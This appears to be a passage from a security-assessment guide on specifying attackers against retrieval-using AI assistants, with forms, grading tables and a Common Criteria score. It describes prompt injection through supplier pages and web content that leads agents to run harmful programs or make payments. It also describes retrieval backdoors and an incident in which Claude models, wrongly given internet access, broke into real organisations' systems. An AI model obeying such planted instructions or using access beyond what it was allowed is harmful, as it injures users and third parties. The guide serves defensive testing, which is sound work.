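If a seeded passage succeeds in 2% of cases, better retrieval can't raise its success rate above 2% per attempt. This limit holds only if the seeded passage has the same wording, labels and neighbours in the context as it would after real retrieval, and if the buyers ask the same questions.

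The wording is easy to overlook, because attackers often change it to improve retrieval. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, an attack tried to get several cooperating GPT-4o agents to run a harmful program. The instruction alone, placed directly in the context, succeeded in 58% of cases. A version with a prefix and a copy of the question succeeded in 80%, though the system had to retrieve it first. The researchers think the added text also made the agents more likely to act on the instruction. The gap may be partly chance, since the 58% varied by 18 points between repetitions. Either way, the plain instruction's success rate isn't an upper limit for the longer version.

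### Starting from the attacker's position

To test reachability, the tester has to give up their own rights for the part of the test that the attacker would carry out. For the supplier, this could work as follows:

1. The company creates a test supplier and adds its page to the indexer's list, as it would for any other supplier.
2. One person plays the attacker. They can edit that page and see what a supplier would see, but they have no login at the buyer's company.
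3. The normal indexer copies the page on its normal schedule.
4. Someone who hasn't seen the attack text writes the buyers' questions.
5. A second person uses administrator rights to read the logs and record how far each attempt got, without telling the attacker.

The administrator's access is harmless in step 5 because it is used only to measure the attack. If the person playing the attacker could read the retrieval logs, the test would involve an attacker who knows more than the one in the specification.

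Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSafe*, show how to record the progress of each attempt. Their benchmark has 328 cases in which hostile content enters an agent system, stays there in some form, and affects a later, harmless request. They grade each run by the furthest stage that the logs support:

- no contact with the hostile content
- contact with it
- influence on the agent's behaviour or stored data
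- survival into the later task
- an attempted harmful action
- a completed violation

The agent's own account of what it did doesn't count as evidence.

Systems with almost the same attack success rate stopped attacks at different stages. A system that never reads the hostile content and one that blocks the harmful action at the last moment could both score zero, but the second depends on a single check. A run that didn't finish goes into a separate category, and a case that doesn't fit a system's design is left out, so neither counts as safe. Without this rule, a failed nightly indexing in the purchasing assistant would look like successful resistance to the attack.

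Zhang and colleagues also removed essential parts of the attack path one at a time. The success rate fell from 25.8% to at most 2.5%, which is good evidence that the attacks caused the violations. For the supplier, running the same questions with and without the altered page serves the same purpose.

### Grading the evidence

For each stage, the assessment should state the evidence that the attacker can get through it. These grades of evidence run from weakest to strongest, with examples for the claim that a supplier's text can reach the assistant's context.

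| Grade | What someone has done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | Nothing | The specification says so |
| Inferred from settings | Read the configuration or documentation | The supplier's page is on the indexer's list |
| Exercised with an attacker-level account | Got through the stage in a test system, using only the attacker's rights | A test supplier edits its page, and a test assistant retrieves the passage |
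| Exercised in the live system | Done the same in the system that people use, with permission | The live assistant retrieves a harmless marker from the test supplier's page |
| Seen in real attacks | Found evidence that an attacker did it | Logs show a real supplier's planted text in a buyer's context |

The grades describe the evidence that a route exists, not how often attacks along it succeed. A route is only as well supported as the stage with the weakest evidence, unless someone has observed the whole route, as Aim Labs did when it sent the EchoLeak email from outside.

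Evidence from real attacks often covers only the early stages. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns from 2026 in which attackers filled pages with keywords to rank highly in search results. In one, they disguised a site as documentation for a software package and used hidden text to instruct AI agents to buy a $3 licence or send a small amount of cryptocurrency. In the other, they imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed models to treat the imitation as the official site.

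| Stage | Evidence from the first campaign | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The attackers published the pages | Seen in real attacks |
| Retrieval | The page ranked at the top of search results, but nobody has shown that a victim's agent opened it | Seen in real attacks for the ranking only |
| Action | 4 of 26 models made the payment in Zscaler's sandbox | Exercised in a test system |
| Effect | No confirmed payment by a victim's agent | Assumed |

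The attackers' wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none were for the small amount the site requested. Zscaler's claim that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact" overstates the results, because the company built the agent itself and gave it a payment tool with no spending limit. In the test of the second campaign, two of the 26 models accepted the imitation DeBank site as genuine under some conditions, but none did when the real site was also in the context.

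The campaigns show that attackers use search ranking to expose agents to hostile pages. For an assistant that searches the open web, an assessor can rely on this evidence for the write stage and part of the retrieval stage. The evidence adds little for the purchasing assistant, whose indexer visits only listed pages.

Claims that a route is closed need the same grading, because a route can be open despite a setting or instruction to the contrary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt stated that Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

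The entry "administrator console: no" in the supplier's access table is still an assumption. Reading the console's access rules would raise it to "inferred from settings". To raise it further, someone with only a supplier's rights has to try to open the console, the memory store and the list of pages to index, and record what happens.

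## Writing the full specification and checking it

A full specification fits on about a page if it is written as a table with one row for each of the six fields. The table has four columns: what the attacker can do, what they cannot do, the evidence for those entries, and what the test did. Above the table, the writer names the system version, the attacker's goal and the event that counts as success.

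Each form should describe one attacker. In *FRAME*, a risk assessment method by Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), the system's owner similarly answers the questionnaire for one type of attacker at a time, such as a customer or an employee, because these types differ in what they know and can do. A form for attackers in general can easily combine the employee's knowledge with the customer's access, and so match no actual attacker.

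| Field | Can | Cannot | Evidence | What the test did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Stores and interfaces the attacker can read, write, invoke or schedule | Every other entry point on the system's list | Access rules, or a trial with the attacker's rights | Which account placed the payload |
| Control | Field, length, format and identity of the attacker's text | Fields, labels and rankings they can't change | Configuration, and a test of how the model reads imitated fields | What text reached the model, and under which label |
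| Knowledge | What they know about each component and the task | What they don't know, including any defence | Public documents, past leaks or an assumption | What the attack's writer had read |
| Observation | What they see after an attempt | Outputs and logs they don't see | A trial from the attacker's position | What the attack's writer saw between attempts |
| Budget | A limit for each resource | Resources they don't have | Prices, account limits or an assumption | How much of each resource the test used |
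| Timing | When they can write and revise | When they can only wait | Schedules and logs | The order of events |

The evidence column uses the grades from the previous section, from "assumed" to "seen in real attacks". The last column lets a reader compare the test with the attacker. If the tester did less than the attacker can, the measured rate may be too low. If the tester did something the attacker can't, the rate may be too high. One test can have both problems, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

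### The supplier's form

All the figures and test results in the two completed forms are invented. The supplier's goal is still to redirect an order away from a company with a better offer. The tester compares each run with the same run without the altered page.

| Field | Can | Cannot | Evidence | What the test did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Edit its own listed pages; read other suppliers' public pages; receive orders and emails; reply to buyers | Open the console, index, memory store or ordering system; send the assistant a request | Exercised on a test system with a supplier's rights | Placed every payload from a test supplier's account |
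| Control | Write any visible text under its own name, with at most 300 words in a passage | Change the company name in the index, other suppliers' pages, the ranking or the spending cap | Exercised; the model never mistook an imitated company name for a real one in 100 trials | Let the normal indexer split and label the text |
| Knowledge | Knows that the assistant sends email and places orders; can guess the model family | Has not seen the policy, ranking method, passage limit, buyers' questions or defences | Inferred from public documents; assumed that nobody has leaked the policy | Gave the attack's writer only public documents and the test supplier's emails |
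| Observation | Sees the orders and emails it receives, the indexer's visits, and everything its own copy does | See the answers to buyers or the retrieval logs | Exercised with a supplier's rights | Kept the logs from the attack's writer |
| Budget | Ten page edits, one employee and one office computer for a month; 50,000 queries to a copy; $2,000, including embedding calls | Use a second company name or pay an insider | Assumed | Used ten edits a month, 30,000 queries to a copy and $1,400 |
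| Timing | Edit at any hour; revise after seeing the day's orders | Change the index between nightly runs; continue after removal from the list | Inferred from the indexer's schedule | Followed the nightly schedule; nobody removed the supplier |

The tester prepared three attacks and ran each through 200 simulated months on a copy of the company's system, with a program revising the text by fixed rules. The best attack redirected at least one order in 4 of the 200 months. This test could support the following claim:

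"Against the supplier in this form, the best of three attacks redirected an order in 4 of 200 simulated months (2%)."

The result doesn't support "at most 2%". If the months are independent, the 95% upper bound for this attack is about 4.5%. To bring the bound down to 2%, the tester would need about 460 months with only four successes in total.

The last column also shows where the test was weaker than the attacker. The tester used only 30,000 of the 50,000 queries, and a real employee could think of revisions that the program's rules don't include. The knowledge row has the weakest evidence, because the company can't easily show that nobody has leaked its policy. A supplier that had seen the policy would need a separate form and test.

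### The policy editor's form

This policy editor is an administrator with a genuine login who acts alone and has the same goal as the supplier. Someone with a stolen password would need a separate form, because they would probably know less about the company and could lose the login at any time.

| Field | Can | Cannot | Evidence | What the test did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Read and write the policy, tool permissions and list of pages in the console; send the assistant requests | Open the ordering system; change the assistant's code; edit the supplier's pages | Exercised on a test system with an ordinary administrator's account | Used that account and no other rights |
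| Control | Save any policy text; remove suppliers from the list | Raise the spending cap; edit the change log | Exercised; attempts to change the cap and the log failed | Added one sentence that favoured the test supplier; left the list alone |
| Knowledge | Knows the policy, the tools, the list of pages and the day of the weekly order review | Know buyers' future questions or the model's weights | Inferred from what the console displays; assumed for the review day | Gave the attack's writer the full policy and the review day |
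| Observation | Sees the answers to their own requests and the change log | See other buyers' conversations or the supplier's records | Exercised with the administrator's account | Checked the new policy with three requests |
| Budget | One policy change and an hour's work | Get help from a second administrator | Assumed | Made one change in each of ten simulated weeks |
| Timing | Save a change at any hour, with effect from the next task | Act after the company withdraws the login | Exercised for the change; inferred for the login | Saved the change on Monday; a colleague who didn't know about it reviewed the orders on Friday |

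The console accepted all ten changes without a second person's approval. The test could support this claim:

"An administrator acting alone changed the policy and redirected orders in all ten simulated weeks. The administrator redirected an average of 31 orders a week before the Friday review, and the reviewer noticed in seven of the weeks."

Based on this claim, the company could improve its process by requiring a second person's approval and by reviewing orders more often or more thoroughly.

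### Ranking two attackers

For a given system and goal, let S(A) be the set of attacks that attacker A's specification allows. The success rate of the best one is

V(A) = max P(success | system, goal, a), over all attacks a in S(A)

If adversary A can do everything B can on every field, S(A) contains every attack in S(B), because A can leave its extra capabilities unused. It follows that V(B) ≤ V(A). For example, a supplier with 20 page edits is at least as dangerous as an otherwise identical one with ten. A defence that keeps V(A) below 1% also keeps V(B) below 1%.

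This ranking applies to the best possible attacks, but a weaker attacker can have a higher measured rate than a stronger one, as in the Progent experiment. When that happens, the tester should use the higher rate for both, as long as the stronger attacker could also have used the weaker one's attack.

Many pairs of adversaries can't be ranked. Suppose one supplier has seen the company's policy but can make only three page edits, while another hasn't seen it but can make 100. In this invented example, an edit succeeds 20% of the time with knowledge of the policy and 1% without it. If attempts were independent, which real ones rarely are, the first supplier would have about a 49% chance of at least one success and the second about 63%.

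| Attacker | No change | Company rewrites its policy | Company limits everyone to three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the old policy, three edits | 49% | 3% | 49% |
| Doesn't know the policy, 100 edits | 63% | 63% | 3% |

Each defence works against only one of them, so it would be misleading to call either attacker "stronger" without naming the defence.

The supplier and the policy editor can't be ranked either. The policy editor seems much more powerful but can't edit the supplier's pages or see the orders the supplier receives. Requiring a second person to approve policy changes would stop an administrator acting alone but wouldn't protect against a hostile product page.

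An assessor who can run only one test can combine the table's two attackers into one who knows the policy and has 100 edits. A defence that holds against this combined attacker holds against both. If the defence fails, the assessor still has to find out whether either attacker could have succeeded alone. If the two might work together, the combined attacker needs 103 edits, because the two can pool their budgets.

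### How the official schemes describe attackers

A customer or regulator may ask for an assessment that uses the terms of an official scheme, but none of the four schemes in this table has an entry for every field.

| Field | NIST AI 100-2, predictive AI | MITRE ATLAS, access categories | CVSS 4.0 | Common Criteria attack potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Query access | Programming interface, product or physical environment | Attack vector; privileges required | Part of window of opportunity |
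| Control | Control of training data, test data, labels, model or source code | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Knowledge | White-box, grey-box or black-box | Full knowledge of the model's internals | No entry | Knowledge of the target |
| Observation | Predictions that the model returns | No separate entry | No entry | No entry |
| Budget | No entry | No entry | No entry | Elapsed time, expertise and equipment |
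| Timing | Training or deployment | No entry | Attack requirements, in part | Window of opportunity |

The table's NIST column shows the six capabilities that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. Its "query access" covers both sending a query and seeing the prediction, so it can't describe someone who can do only one of these. NIST puts knowledge of a system's defences under "white-box". Its separate list for generative AI would fit the supplier better because it includes control of resources, such as web pages, that the model reads while working. Shapira and colleagues point out that NIST standardises the terminology but leaves system owners to decide which risks to address first.

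Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists "AI Model Access" as a tactic. MITRE's *AI Model Access* describes access ranging from full knowledge of the model's internals, through access to the physical environment where the system collects data, to use of a public programming interface or a product that contains the model. The supplier and the policy editor would probably both have indirect access through a product. An assessor can use the category to find related attacks, but it doesn't show whether the attacker can edit a page or rewrite the policy.

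CVSS 4.0 scores the severity of software vulnerabilities. Besides the metrics in the table, it covers user interaction and attack complexity, which concerns the defences an attacker has to get around. It has no metric for how much the attacker knows or how many attempts they need. A scorer could arguably record the employee's question in EchoLeak as passive rather than active user interaction, but neither label would show how often an employee asks a question that retrieves the email.

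The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of IT products. The points for an attack are in the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (Common Criteria, 2022), the newest edition listed in Common Criteria's *Publications*. Evaluators must also apply the latest list of corrections, but the 27 most recent corrections to the methodology, dated 15 October 2025, don't change the points (Common Criteria, 2025).

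### A worked Common Criteria score

The Common Criteria score measures how much an attack requires of the attacker, so a low score means an easy attack. Suppose the supplier practiced on a copy for one week, then edited its real page for less than three weeks before the attack succeeded.

| Factor | Levels and points | The supplier's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 | Up to one month: 4 |
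| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 | Proficient employee: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | Public information: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 | Less than a month of access: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 | Office computer: 0 |

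The total is

4 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 11

A total of 0 to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. The supplier's attack scores 11, so it is Enhanced-Basic. A product that fails against it can pass only the two lowest of the five levels of vulnerability analysis.

If the evaluator rated the employee as a layman, the total would drop to 8 and the product would fail all five levels. The result therefore depends on how the evaluator judges one person's skill. Common Criteria warns that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

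### What the total leaves out

Very different attacks can have the same total score. An attack that needs only one closely guarded secret scores 11 for critical knowledge and zero for the other factors, if the attacker can act within a day with standard equipment and unlimited access. Changing the secret would stop this attack and limiting page edits might stop the supplier's, but neither measure would stop the other attack.

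The total can also give the wrong impression of who poses a threat. The policy editor's attack takes less than a day and needs no special skill. It scores only 8, with 7 points for sensitive knowledge and 1 for easy access, so it rates as easier than the supplier's. The attack needs an administrator's login, but none of the five factors gives points for having the right account, so evaluators have to state separately whether they trust administrators.

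The score also omits the probability of success, so the attack would get 11 points whether it worked in 2% of months or 80%. Common Criteria lets an evaluator depart from the basic rating when an attack relies on an unlikely chance event, but gives no formula for doing so.

Even the methodology's official example is hard to reproduce. In it, an attacker guesses a four-digit code at 60 guesses an hour and needs about 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack 1 point in total. But the methodology's own table gives 1 point for an attack that takes between a day and a week, and another for "easy" access, so the total should be 2. The example also rates the attack below Basic, although Basic starts at 0. Readers can find these errors only because the example describes each factor.

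Other schemes keep the individual values for the same reason. FIRST, which owns CVSS, requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the values behind it. *RMF* (2024), a method for measuring risks to machine learning in areas such as self-driving cars, has users interpret four values separately instead of giving a single figure for the attacker's effort. If a customer asks for a Common Criteria score, the assessor should attach the five ratings and the completed form.

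Some technologies have their own versions of the points table. The smartcard version scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, as GlobalPlatform (2026) shows in a comparison with the general table. This resembles the distinction between preparation and live attempts. GlobalPlatform also calls attacks that scale to many connected devices "catastrophic", which is relevant to assistants because one prepared text may work on thousands of them. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, includes a factor for access to samples of the device.

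ISO is developing a table for deep learning in ISO/IEC 25959, but it may not help much with assistants because it is primarily for image recognition. People may still use it in other fields. The project was at the comment stage in mid-2026. A related project, ISO/IEC 26160, concerns the evaluation of AI functionality, according to the Common Criteria users' forum (CCUF, 2026).

### Common faults

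| Fault | How it shows in a report |
|---|---|
| Fields contradict each other | The attacker "sees no output" but revises the text after reading the assistant's replies |
| The attacker gets credit for the tester's rights | The methods section says the tester inserted a document into the index, but the conclusion is about anyone with a website |
| Attempts have no definition | The report gives a success rate "within ten attempts" without saying whether these are ten texts or ten runs of one text |
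| The attacker doesn't know the defence, and the report gives no reason | Every attack is older than the defence, or comes unchanged from a benchmark |
| "Cannot" entries are missing | The report lists what the attacker can write but never mentions memory or the console |
| The report compares figures for different attackers | A table ranks attacks or defences by success rate, with no column for access or budget |

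Contradictions are easiest to find by reading the rows in pairs. The tester's method should match the knowledge row, since an attack that needs the model's gradients is impossible without the weights of that model or a similar one. Any changes to the attack between attempts should match the observation row.

The timing row also has to match the test. If a specification includes an attacker who plants a note in memory for a later session, but the tester resets memory after every task, the test cannot detect the attack. In a survey of work up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks across several sessions. Chu was the only person classifying the papers, and Pulipaka and colleagues have run tests of this kind, but it is still worth checking whether a benchmark covers multiple sessions before relying on its results.

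It can be reasonable to assume that the attacker doesn't know the defence. The supplier's form makes this assumption because the supplier has no login and the company hasn't published its checks. The report should give that reason and limit its claim to attackers who don't know the defence. If the only reason is that designing a new attack would have taken too long, the report should say so and not claim that the defence resists attackers who know about it.

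Comparing attackers is a particular problem for systems that retrieve documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, groups several as backdoor attacks, which take effect only when a trigger is present. AgentPoison's attacker plants documents and knows the internals of both the retriever and the model. PR-Attack's attacker puts the trigger in the instruction prompt, and TrojanRAG's trains a compromised retriever. Ranking these three by success rate would compare attackers with quite different capabilities. The survey also cites leaks of retrieved documents in up to 94% of cases for an attacker who tampered with the system during fine-tuning. That figure is little evidence of what an attacker who can only send the system questions could achieve.

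Two rates are easiest to compare when the system, goal, attacker and definition of an attempt are all the same. If only the attackers differ and one can do everything the other can, a reader can still draw limited conclusions from the comparison.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Find the system version, the attacker's goal and the event that counts as success. Return the report if any of these is missing.
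2. Check the "can" and "cannot" columns against the system's full list of entry points. Every entry point should appear in at least one column.
3. Read the six rows against each other and look for contradictions.
4. Follow the payload from the attacker's account to the harmful effect. Mark every stage where the tester used rights that the attacker doesn't have.
5. Compare the test with the "can" column, and list what the attacker could have done that the tester didn't try.
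6. Check whether the attacker knew the defence and could revise the attack. If not, look for the reason.
7. Find the definition of an attempt and the number of independent cases, then recalculate the rate and its upper bound.
8. For every comparison with another figure, check that the attackers match or can be ranked.
9. Rewrite the main claim as one sentence that names the attacker and the budget. Ask the report's writer to remove any conclusion that goes further.
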